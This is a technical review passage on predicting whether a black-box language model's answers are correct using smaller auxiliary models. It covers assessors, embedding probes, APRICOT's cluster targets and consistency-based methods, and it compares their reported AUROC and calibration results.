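A surrogate's confidence can predict the generator's errors only if the surrogate is less certain on questions that are hard for it, and many of the same questions are hard for both models. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, September 2026) casts doubt on the first condition for very small models. Mudgal ran models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks and measured the average entropy of the tokens they wrote. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, the average entropy was effectively zero (below 0.01 bits) for both right and wrong answers, so it could not be used even to break ties.

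The result in 32 of 35 combinations is weaker evidence than it appears. Mudgal paired small models with larger ones to test whether hard questions could be sent to the larger model, and used some small models in more than one pair. Because there are only four different small models, the 35 combinations cover 20 distinct cases, each with 20 to 50 questions.

Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a reported entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that puts almost all its probability on D would hardly ever produce that spread, so the reported entropy may not describe the distribution the answers were sampled from. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% on WinoGrande, although guessing between the two options in each question would give 50%. This suggests that the software often failed to recognise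 the model's answers.

Gorbett and Jana's results suggest the opposite for two models of the same families and sizes. On trivia questions without a supporting text, token entropy separated each model's own right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.782 for the 0.5B Qwen model and 0.840 for the 1B Llama model. On MMLU the figures were only 0.588 and 0.654. Small models' token probabilities therefore contain information about difficulty, at least when the model has to produce a fact, but much less when it picks from a list. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that a 3B model was sometimes highly confident in wrong answers on a scoring task. A surrogate that works on one kind of question may fail on another, so a user needs some graded answers to test it on their own questions.

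### The generator or the question

Even where a surrogate works, these experiments can't show whether its signal concerns the generator or only the difficulty of the question. In the original method, the formula makes the surrogate's confidence depend on the question alone, so GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all get the same score on a given question, even if one is right and another is wrong. The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that difficulty alone can still produce a respectable AUROC.

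A surrogate's probabilities should become less useful as the gap in ability between it and the generator grows, and the results fit that. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own answers, 0.708 for GPT-3.5's, 0.671 for Claude-v1.3's and 0.657 for GPT-4's. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had almost the same accuracy, while Claude's was about seven points higher and GPT-4's about fifteen. Four generators are too few to establish a trend, and the closed models differ in more than accuracy. A decline is still plausible, because a small surrogate has trouble with most of the questions that a strong generator gets wrong, but also with many that the generator gets right.

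Scoring the generator's actual tokens measures how plausible the answer is under the surrogate model, without using the generator's own probabilities. Two generators that write the same sentence therefore get the same score, even if one of them was almost as likely to write something else.

Among the methods that need only text, only distillation could give the surrogate information about a particular generator, because the surrogate learns from that generator's responses. The gain of 0.03 on TruthfulQA is small, and its cause is uncertain. Half of the training prompts came from the evaluation dataset, so the surrogate may just have adapted to that type of question and the style of a typical answer. Cui and colleagues compare the distilled surrogate with one without this training, which can't separate that effect from learning about GPT-4 in particular. A better test would be to score GPT-4's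 answers with a surrogate distilled from a different generator. If that surrogate did just as well, little of the gain would come from information specific to GPT-4.

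## Experiments that predict success from the question alone

Most surrogate methods work without graded answers, so they can't account for a particular generator's past performance. Someone who has graded answers can train a small classifier to learn which kinds of question the generator tends to get right. The classifier can then estimate the generator's chance of answering a new question correctly before the generator writes anything.

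Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the term *assessor* for a predictor of this kind. An assessor estimates

$$\hat R(r \mid \pi, \mu),$$

the probability of a result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ meets a problem $\mu$. Benchmark reports usually average the test results into one accuracy figure, whereas an assessor learns from the individual results. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, contrast assessors, which predict an outcome in advance, with verifiers, which check it afterwards. The profile can be as simple as the model's name or size. For a new model, it can be the model's results on a few reference questions, as Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) proposed in *100 instances is all you need*.

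### An early test on GPT-3

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes an assessor for data-wrangling tasks, such as converting dates written in different styles into one format. Each prompt contained up to ten worked examples and one new item, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The generators were four sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and 22 Google models with 2 million to 128 billion parameters.

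The assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees, not a language model. Its inputs were facts about the generator, such as its size, and 54 yes-or-no features of each string in the prompt, such as whether it starts with a digit. A prompt with two worked examples contains five strings (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), giving 270 features. The researchers put all attempts at the same item in either the training or the test data, so that the forest could not use one generator's failure on an item to predict another's.

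On GPT-3's results, the forest had an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.929 and 0.110 for GPT-3's own answer probabilities. It came this close without running GPT-3, but the task made prediction easier than usual. Accuracy rises steeply with the number of worked examples in the prompt. In earlier work, the largest GPT-3 went from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten. Because the AUROC pools prompts of all lengths, part of the score comes from telling short prompts from long ones. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the generator's identity and size, the AUROC on the combined results fell from about 0.91 to about 0.87, so most of the signal was in the prompt.

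They also tried a rule that skips any prompt with a predicted chance of success below 1%. It would have saved 5,340 calls to GPT-3, 21.7% of the total, and avoided 46% of the failures, but also lost 226 correct answers. GPT-3 therefore succeeded on 4.2% of the skipped prompts, so the forest's lowest estimates were too low by a factor of at least four.

### From hand-made features to embeddings

Features such as "starts with a digit" suit dates and phone numbers but are of little use for history questions. An embedding can represent any text, so it makes the method usable on ordinary questions. The researcher runs the generator once on each question of a labelled set and grades the answers. The researcher also passes each question, without the answer, through a small open model, saves the resulting embedding, and fits a probe that predicts the grade from it. Scoring a new question takes only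 one pass through the small model. The user can see the score before paying for the generator, and can skip the call or send the question to another model.

An invented example shows what the probe learns. Suppose an embedding has a single entry $h$, which is 0 for questions about well-known subjects and 1 for questions about obscure ones. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and few have such a clear meaning.) The generator answers 100 questions of each kind and gets 90 of the first and 30 of the second right. Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression reproduces these frequencies:

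$$\hat p = \sigma(2.20 - 3.04\,h).$$

A new question about the capital of France has $h = 0$ and gets a score of 0.90. A question about who was mayor of a small town in 1931 has $h = 1$ and gets a score of 0.30. If the user keeps only questions with a score of 0.90, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and coverage falls to 50%.

Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in 6,300 of them, lower in 300, and the same in 3,000, which count as half. AUROC is therefore 0.81, although the probe gives the same score to all questions of the same kind. For well-known subjects, it gives 0.90 to both the ninety right answers and the ten wrong ones.

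### Assessors on broader sets of questions

Language models often fail unpredictably, even on basic common-sense reasoning. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing how well assessors predict these errors on individual prompts. A good assessor would help users identify a "safe zone" of prompts on which a model is reliable.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested assessors on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers trained three kinds of assessor for each of 15 generators. The generators' accuracy on the questions ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

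One assessor was a random forest on averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word the same vector in every context. Another was LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The third was a random forest that estimated the probability of success from 19 numbers. For 18 of them, an LLM used written rubrics to rate the question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning it requires, from 0 to 5 or more. The last number measured how hard the answer is to guess. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the generators, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

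| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, averaged word vectors came within 0.04 of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Training on them took 160 seconds per generator on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuning took 300 hours on a GPU. Vocabulary alone can reveal which benchmark a question comes from, and that can be enough for a high AUROC. If the two kinds of subject in the invented example were instead two benchmarks on which the generator's accuracy is 90% and 30%, an assessor that recognised only the benchmark would have the same AUROC of 0.81.

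The last row of the table supports this reading. On new benchmarks, the word vectors fell to chance on average and to 0.398 for GPT-4o, which is clearly worse than chance. The test design may explain part of this drop. If there were only two benchmarks, for example, an assessor trained on the easy one would give every hard question 0.90, and one trained on the hard one would give every easy question 0.30. Pooling these scores would rank the hard questions above the easy ones.

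Demand ratings held up better on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o. They describe difficulty in terms that apply to any question, so an assessor doesn't have to recognise the source. Calibration also worsened less, with average ECE rising from 0.011 on familiar tasks to 0.037 on new benchmarks, compared with a rise from 0.043 to 0.121 for the fine-tuned LLaMA. But Zhou and colleagues needed almost 290,000 ratings from an LLM, and every new question requires 18 more, which removes much of the saving that makes a small auxiliary model attractive.

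### Small models' embeddings and stronger generators

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested the embedding method with auxiliary models smaller and weaker than the generator, which is the case that matters most for closed generators. They took question embeddings from fifteen open models and trained a lightweight probe to predict whether a stronger black-box generator would answer correctly. The study covered two generators and six benchmarks.

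With embeddings from Llama3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Using its scores for selective prediction raised the generator's accuracy by up to 17.9%. The gain depends on how many questions the user is willing to leave unanswered.

Lucky guesses on MMLU's four-option questions explain little of the difference. Suppose a generator can reliably answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time. A probe that perfectly separated the two groups would still have an AUROC of 0.93. More plausibly, the difference arises because success on trivia depends heavily on how well known the subject is, which the names in a question tend to reveal. Two exam questions on the same topic can use similar vocabulary but differ greatly in difficulty. The signal was also weaker on SuperGPQA, which Zhu and colleagues classify as requiring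 a lot of reasoning.

The probe's performance depended more on "representational compatibility" between the small model's embeddings and the generator's correctness than on the small model's size. A linear probe divides the embedding space with a flat boundary, so it works well if most questions the generator gets wrong lie on one side and most it gets right lie on the other. The small model can separate questions this way without knowing any of the answers. A larger model may know more answers and still arrange the questions in a way that has little to do with the generator's failures.

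This is a weaker requirement than a surrogate has to meet. A surrogate has to be less certain on the questions that the generator fails, whereas a probe learns the connection from graded answers and can use any consistent difference between the embeddings of questions the generator gets right and those it gets wrong. Without those grades, it is hard to know how well a small model's embeddings will predict a generator's correctness. A user can collect one set of graded answers, try several small models on it, and pick the best using questions set aside for that choice. Choosing the best of fifteen models on the final test questions would overstate its performance.

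The results depended little on the settings used to generate the answers, on whether right or wrong answers were in the majority, or on how the researchers combined token vectors into one embedding. But a probe trained on one dataset of questions transferred poorly to another, much as the word vectors in the *General Scales* study failed on new benchmarks.

*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, made the broader claim that smaller models could predict "with high accuracy" a frontier model's probability of giving a factually correct answer. The 2026 paper calls the estimates useful and the probes "lightweight in-distribution confidence estimators", meaning they are meant for questions like those in the training data. This description fits the evidence better, since an AUROC of 0.643 on MMLU is well above chance but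 far from high accuracy. A user who changes the type of question may also have to grade answers again.

### What the wording of a question gives away

An auxiliary model can be far smaller than LLaMA-3-8B and still predict success on some datasets. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict LLaMA-3-8B's success from the question alone. They chose it because it captures a sentence's general subject and form but is too small to hold much factual knowledge. A classifier on its embeddings achieved an AUROC of 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and 0.667 on Mintaka, a set of more complex questions.

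Success can be predicted from the question alone because models find some kinds of question harder than others. LLaMA's accuracy on ParaRel varied widely between subject areas, so recognising a question's area helped predict whether LLaMA would answer it correctly. Accuracy also varied with the form of the question. On Mintaka, LLaMA got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Any model whose knowledge stops at a fixed date may also get questions wrong when the answer changes over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?"

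Some of the regularities come from the answer key. In ParaRel, the only correct answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. If many questions about a person's field have this flaw, a probe learns to give all of them a low score. It then predicts the grader's mistakes, and its AUROC may fall if someone corrects the key.

Seo and colleagues tested how well success can be predicted without these cues. When they trained on 15 ParaRel subject areas and tested on 16 others, the small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576. On Mintaka, they removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions and used different subject areas for training and testing, which lowered it from 0.667 to 0.616. The AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states also fell on the new ParaRel areas, from 0.888 to 0.703, so a probe can rely on the same cues even when it has access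 to the generator.

They call the use of such cues benchmark hacking, which seems too harsh for some cues. If a generator is better at yes-or-no questions, a user whose future questions have the same mix of types should take that into account. The ParaRel test also changes two things at once: it removes the benefit of recognising a subject area, and it tests the probe on areas it has never encountered. The cues become a problem when the mix of questions changes, or when someone takes a high AUROC as evidence that the small model can detect what the generator has learned.

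This affects how to interpret Zhu and colleagues' result of 0.834 on TriviaQA. The result shows that a question-only probe can be useful, but not that the probe needs the knowledge inside an 8-billion-parameter model. Training a probe on a very small encoder with the same questions and grades would show how much the larger model adds.

### Errors that a question can't reveal

A question-only estimator has a different target from the one at the start. For a question $x$, it estimates the generator's average success over all the answers $y$ it might give:

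$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_y P_G(y \mid x)\,P(\text{correct} \mid x, y),$$

where $P_G(y \mid x)$ is the generator's probability of writing $y$. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts. The best possible question-only score is 0.6 for every attempt, including the four that fail. A careless slip in arithmetic or a wrong date in an otherwise sound answer leaves the score unchanged.

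If the generator always gives the same answer to a given question, the question determines whether that answer is right, and a question-only estimator could in principle be perfect. It would have to capture every gap in the generator's knowledge, including the isolated ones. A probe trained on a few thousand graded answers learns broad patterns, so it can correctly predict that the generator does well on European history and still miss the generator's error about the date of one treaty.

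The method has one advantage over repeated sampling, which misses mistakes that the generator makes every time. If such mistakes are common on a certain type of question, training on graded answers will lower a question-only probe's score for that type. The probe will still miss recurring mistakes on isolated questions.

A model's confidence after answering a question contains information that its confidence beforehand lacks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared the two across frontier and open models and found that confidence given after the solution was consistently better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. The models in that experiment were judging themselves, but an outside estimator that never receives the answer also lacks this information.

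### Generators that reason before they answer

Reasoning at length gives a generator more chances to recover from a poor start, but also more chances to go wrong on an easy problem, and both could make the outcome harder to predict from the question. In the *General Scales* study, the reasoning models of the time were still quite predictable on familiar tasks. Using demand ratings, the AUROC was 0.853 for o1 and 0.860 for o1-mini, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4o. The difference was larger on unfamiliar material. Moving from new tasks to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.12 for the six reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the nine others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few very hard questions to challenge the strongest models, so some of this drop may come from the choice of questions.

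*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) offers less direct evidence, but it covers newer reasoning models. It trained probes on a model's own hidden states just before the model began to answer. These probes predicted success better than question length or weighted word counts. With GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, success became steadily harder to predict as the reasoning level rose. On competition mathematics, the probe's estimate of how hard problems were for the model also moved further from how hard they were for people. An outside model that has learned which problems look hard may therefore become a worse guide when the generator reasons for longer.

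Small models' representations contain information about how much work a problem will take. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes on four models predicted how many tokens a Qwen model would generate for a problem, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 between predicted and actual lengths. But length is only a stand-in for difficulty, because a generator can succeed after reasoning for a long time or fail after answering a misleading question quickly.

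Difficulty can also explain results that seem to concern the reasoning itself. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether summaries of a model's internal activity during a run predict its outcome better than the problem's difficulty alone. On new problems, the summaries did not detectably improve AUROC, and none of the windows tested, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, helped. The researchers also rebuilt an earlier positive result, and its signal fell to chance when they held difficulty constant by comparing runs on the same problem. A question-only estimator is always at chance in that comparison, because it gives every run on a problem the same score.

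## Experiments that judge the question and the answer together

An auxiliary model that receives both the question and the answer can give different scores to different attempts at the same question, unlike a question-only estimator. This helps if the text of wrong answers differs systematically from that of right ones.

### What the text of an answer adds

Some of the useful differences between right and wrong answers are in their form. A generator may hedge more often when it is wrong, write more when it has no specific fact to give, or answer a question about a date without giving one. An auxiliary model can learn these patterns from graded answers without any knowledge of the subject. However, the patterns differ between generators, and hedging is little help in identifying wrong answers if a generator hedges all of its answers.

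When the generator writes out its reasoning, the auxiliary model has more material to judge. For example, a line stating that 17 × 6 is 112 is wrong regardless of the question. However, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and a longer text also contains more details unrelated to correctness.

The auxiliary model may also encode the correct answer. If it has learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can learn to give "Sydney" a low score. This signal is direct evidence of whether an answer is true, but it is available only for facts the auxiliary model encodes. A small model encodes far fewer facts than a frontier generator, and it probably lacks the obscure facts that the generator gets wrong.

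### APRICOT and its cluster targets

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets), which needs only the generator's text and a set of graded answers. The generator first answers 12,000 training questions. An automatic rule marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer word for word or if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeds 0.3.

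A small sentence-embedding model then turns each question, without its answer, into a vector, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups vectors that lie close together. HDBSCAN does not require a preset number of clusters, and Ulmer and colleagues set only a minimum cluster size of three. Most clusters were small, such as one with three questions about outlaws of the American West. The generator's accuracy within a cluster becomes the training target for every question in it.

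The last step fine-tunes DeBERTaV3, a small text encoder, on the question and answer together, which changes the encoder's own weights. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\hat p_i - \frac{1}{|\mathcal C(i)|}\sum_{j\in \mathcal C(i)} \mathbf 1\{\text{answer } j \text{ is correct}\}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the encoder's score for answer $i$ and $\mathcal C(i)$ is the cluster that contains question $i$.

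Another real cluster contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. The answers and scores below are invented.

| Quantity | Generator's answer | Correct? | Target | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pint | 20 | yes | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Half a pint | 10 | yes | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| A quarter of a pint | 4 | no | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.071 |

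The loss most heavily penalizes the low score for the wrong answer, which is the score a user would value most. The loss reaches zero only if all three answers get 0.67. If the targets were right-or-wrong labels, it would reach zero when the two right answers got 1 and the wrong one got 0.

Cluster targets can still help because a single label is a noisy measure of a probability. If the generator has a 60% chance of being right on each of several similar questions, one label is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The average of three independent labels has a standard deviation of 0.28. With less noise, the encoder has fewer lucky and unlucky results to memorise, so it is less likely to become overconfident. This advantage would disappear with unlimited data. An encoder trained on right-or-wrong labels would then learn the probability that the particular answer is correct, while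 one trained on cluster targets would learn something closer to the average for similar questions.

The loss of ranking within a cluster is also smaller than the example suggests, because each answer's own result counts toward its target. In a cluster of three, that result makes up a third of the target, so across many such clusters a correct answer's target is 0.33 higher than that of a wrong answer whose two neighbours did equally well. The encoder can still learn which answers look wrong, but from a weaker signal.

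### APRICOT's results

Ulmer and colleagues tested two generators, Vicuna 7B (an open model built on Llama 2) and GPT-3.5. The questions came from TriviaQA and from CoQA, where the generator answers conversational questions about a passage it is given. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Generator, dataset and accuracy | Sequence likelihood | Stated confidence (%) | APRICOT, right-or-wrong labels | APRICOT, cluster targets |
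|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA (58%) | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.16 | 0.83, 0.09 |
| Vicuna, CoQA (44%) | 0.69, 0.08 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.82, 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA (85%) | 0.69, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.01 | 0.65, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA (55%) | 0.70, 0.11 | 0.54, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.81, 0.02 |

APRICOT with cluster targets had or tied for the highest AUROC in every row. Its margin over sequence likelihood, the length-normalised probability of the answer, is uncertain for Vicuna on TriviaQA. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for the raw likelihood and 0.70 after a rescaling that should preserve the ranking. The two figures are reversed for answers with written-out reasoning, so two entries are probably swapped. If so, the true margin is either 0.04 or 0.13.

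APRICOT's result for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA is weak in absolute terms. Its Brier score was 0.12, only slightly better than the 0.13 from giving every answer a confidence of 85%. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than APRICOT here, but an AUROC of only 0.63.

Cluster targets improved calibration in all four cases without worsening ranking overall. Part of the improvement may come from the loss function, which changed along with the targets. For right-or-wrong labels, Ulmer and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss with weights that make correct and wrong answers count equally overall. These weights pull the scores toward 50%. On GPT-3.5's trivia answers, an encoder that had learned nothing would output 50%, although 85% of the answers were correct. In the other three cases, accuracy was close enough to 50% that the weights matter much less, and cluster targets still had clearly lower ECEs, so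 the targets themselves probably help. However, right-or-wrong labels don't always lead to poor calibration. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used them to train an estimator on a generator's hidden states and reported an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 in mathematics.

A further experiment measured how much the answer contributes. With the question alone, the cluster version had AUROCs of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on CoQA for Vicuna. Adding the answer raised them to 0.83 and 0.82. For GPT-3.5, the answer raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on CoQA but only from 0.71 to 0.72 on TriviaQA, a difference well within the margin of error. It is hard to judge the difficulty of a CoQA question such as "Who was killed?" from the question alone, so the answer adds more. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's mistakes may have been too plausible for a small encoder to distinguish from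 its correct answers.

Giving the encoder the generator's step-by-step reasoning as well did not improve the ranking. For Vicuna, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 and from 0.82 to 0.74. For GPT-3.5, it stayed at 0.72 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on CoQA. The paper's figures show only a slight improvement in calibration, although its discussion describes a further gain from reasoning. Adding the generator's stated confidence to the question and answer left AUROC unchanged or slightly lower, but reduced ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

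### Perturbed prompts and repeated answers

A user who can make more calls to the model can test whether its answer stays the same when the prompt changes slightly. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) combines six checks. One repeats the same prompt with different sampling settings. Four alter the passage, or the question if there is no passage, by translating it into French and back, reordering sentences that contain names, repeating one of those sentences, or deleting common words such as "the". The last check splits a longer answer into parts and uses a separate language model to estimate whether the parts contradict each other.

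Each of the first five checks produces five replies, which give two features: the number of different meanings and the average word overlap between replies. Suppose the question is which country Normandy is in, and five paraphrased prompts produce "France" three times, "Denmark" once and "Iceland" once. There are three meanings, and three of the ten pairs match, so the average overlap is 0.3. Logistic regression, trained on 1,000 graded answers, turns all the features into a probability that the answer is correct.

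The test covered four question-answering datasets and four generators (Llama 2 13B, Flan-UL2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4). The method's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 and was higher than that of the best of seven untrained methods in all sixteen combinations of dataset and generator. The gain was as large as 0.14 for Llama 2 and Mistral but only 0.02 to 0.05 for GPT-4, whose averaged stated confidence was already a strong baseline. The untrained methods still scored lower when given the same number of generator calls. The method did much worse on summaries, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.77, and word overlap between samples worked better for one of the two summarisation models.

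The question-answering results may be somewhat inflated, because ROUGE measures both the overlap between replies and the correctness of the answer. A generator that words a correct answer differently each time can score low on both measures, a kind of correlated grading error that Santilli and colleagues warned about. The effect is probably limited, since most prompts asked for answers of fewer than five words. A more basic weakness is that the method, like repeated sampling, misses errors that the generator makes every time.

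Pedapati and colleagues also applied an estimator trained on one generator to the other three without retraining. Over the 48 combinations on the question-answering datasets, AUROC averaged about 0.02 lower than with the generator's own estimator, and the largest drop was 0.08. For example, an estimator trained on Mistral's answers reached 0.95 on GPT-4's trivia answers, while the estimator trained on GPT-4's own answers reached 0.96.

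The estimator transfers only a rule for weighing agreement between replies. It brings no knowledge of which questions the new generator gets wrong, because that generator still has to produce all the replies from which the features are computed. The result also concerns ranking, and calibration is less likely to transfer because the same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracy in a different generator.

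### Follow-up questions to the generator

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, keep the answer fixed and question the generator about it. They use roughly 50 follow-up prompts, most of them written by GPT-4, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a follow-up $q_j$, the feature is

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j).$$

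The full set also includes the generator's confidence before and after answering and the probabilities it assigned to its answer. A linear classifier trained on graded answers learns how much weight to give each input, so the method does not need to assume that any reply is true.

On two sets of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD, Sam and colleagues report a higher AUROC for their classifier than for every alternative they tried, including a linear probe on Llama 3's hidden states. The advantage over a single confidence question varied. A classifier trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.798 for the generator's confidence after answering. When the classifier was trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, the figures were 0.793 and 0.782. A classifier moved from Llama 3 8B to the 70B version had an AUROC of 0.830, compared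 with 0.782.

The method requires token probabilities, so it normally needs grey-box access. Users who see only text can estimate each probability by asking the same follow-up question several times, though this takes many short calls. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 with 5 to 25 samples per probability, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02.

### Comparisons on later benchmarks and models

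These methods all predict whether an answer is right or wrong, which suits short factual answers better than essays or code. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for predicting a quality score between 0 and 1 instead. The benchmark, retitled *PIE* in January 2026, covers eleven datasets, including summarisation, translation, code and long answers, with Llama 3.2 11B as the main generator.

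Hsu and colleagues compared two designs. One is a random forest fitted to a single confidence feature, either the generator's stated confidence or the agreement among three outputs. The other is an LLM judge that predicts the score after seeing up to 16 graded examples. The random forest's root-mean-square error was 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the feature, and the judge's was 0.22 to 0.23. But the judge was the same 11-billion-parameter model that wrote the outputs, so the result is weak evidence about how a stronger judge would perform.

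The benchmark's most practical claim is that 16 graded examples are enough, but the best feature's error was 0.17 with either four or 16 examples and 0.14 with the full training set. If a model always predicted the average score, its error would level off after just as few examples. Scores hardly vary on several measures, and for the fluency of summaries, all seven features gave the same error, 0.02. Hsu and colleagues note that predicted and actual scores were also poorly correlated for the summary measures, so the low error there is no evidence that the method can tell a good summary from a bad one.

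Agreement between outputs nevertheless beat stated confidence on average. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, by Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, also found that consistency-based methods, which rely on such agreement, performed best among the black-box estimators it tested on database queries.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison for short answers, testing three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four datasets. Its method uses accuracy on similar questions as an input, whereas APRICOT uses it as the target. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set and counts how many the generator answered correctly. Logistic regression or a random forest combines this count with the generator's stated confidence and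 measures of agreement among 21 answers. Two answers to similar questions can therefore get very different scores if their other features differ.

| AUROC for GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | Best agreement measure | Combined, one answer | Combined, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
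| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The full combination beat the better of its two ingredients in eleven of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, by about 0.03 on average. With only one answer, adding the record of similar questions improved on stated confidence alone by about 0.015. Past accuracy on similar questions therefore helps, but the gain is small compared with APRICOT's over Vicuna's nearly useless stated confidence. Mbacke and colleagues also tried adding the question embeddings themselves and found no consistent improvement.

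APRICOT did very badly in the same test, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.54. These figures probably reflect failed training more than the limits of the method. On SciQ its ECE was above 0.9 for all three models, so it gave scores near zero to answers that were nearly all correct. Mbacke and colleagues used the default settings in APRICOT's code, whereas Ulmer and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each generator and dataset, with 50 trial runs each. Users of APRICOT should expect to run a similar search. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) adds that the auxiliary model needs retraining for every new generator.

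The methods differ most in how often they call the generator after it has given its answer.

| Method | Extra generator calls per answer |
|---|---|
| APRICOT (question and answer only) | 0 |
| Hsu and colleagues, agreement among three outputs | 2 |
| Mbacke and colleagues, one answer | 1, to ask for confidence |
| Mbacke and colleagues, 21 answers | about 21 |
| Pedapati and colleagues | 24, or 14 with three replies per check |
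| Sam and colleagues, with token probabilities | about 50 |
| Sam and colleagues, text only | about 250 to 1,250 |

A call that asks a follow-up question costs less than one that resamples an answer, because the follow-up needs only a one-word reply and a resampled answer may run to pages. Cutting Pedapati and colleagues' method from five replies per check to three lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. APRICOT makes no extra calls but needs the most grading, with 12,000 training answers for each generator and dataset. Avoiding extra calls matters most when the generator is expensive and the questions keep coming from the same source.

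### Useful scores without a diagnosis

These experiments support the claim that text alone can yield a useful confidence estimate for questions like those in the training data. They show much less about why a particular answer is wrong. A low APRICOT score may mean that the topic is hard for the generator, that the answer has an unusual length, that the encoder has detected a false statement, or that it predicts the grading rule will reject the answer's wording. Ulmer and colleagues call for research into which parts of the input the encoder relies on.

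Sam and colleagues found evidence against reading a generator's responses to follow-up questions about its own answer as an explanation. They replaced the questions with unrelated passages of ordinary text and again recorded the probability of "yes". The resulting features were often worse than those from real questions, but they still predicted correctness and sometimes did better. The classifier evidently uses shifts in the generator's output probabilities that need not reflect any judgment about the answer.

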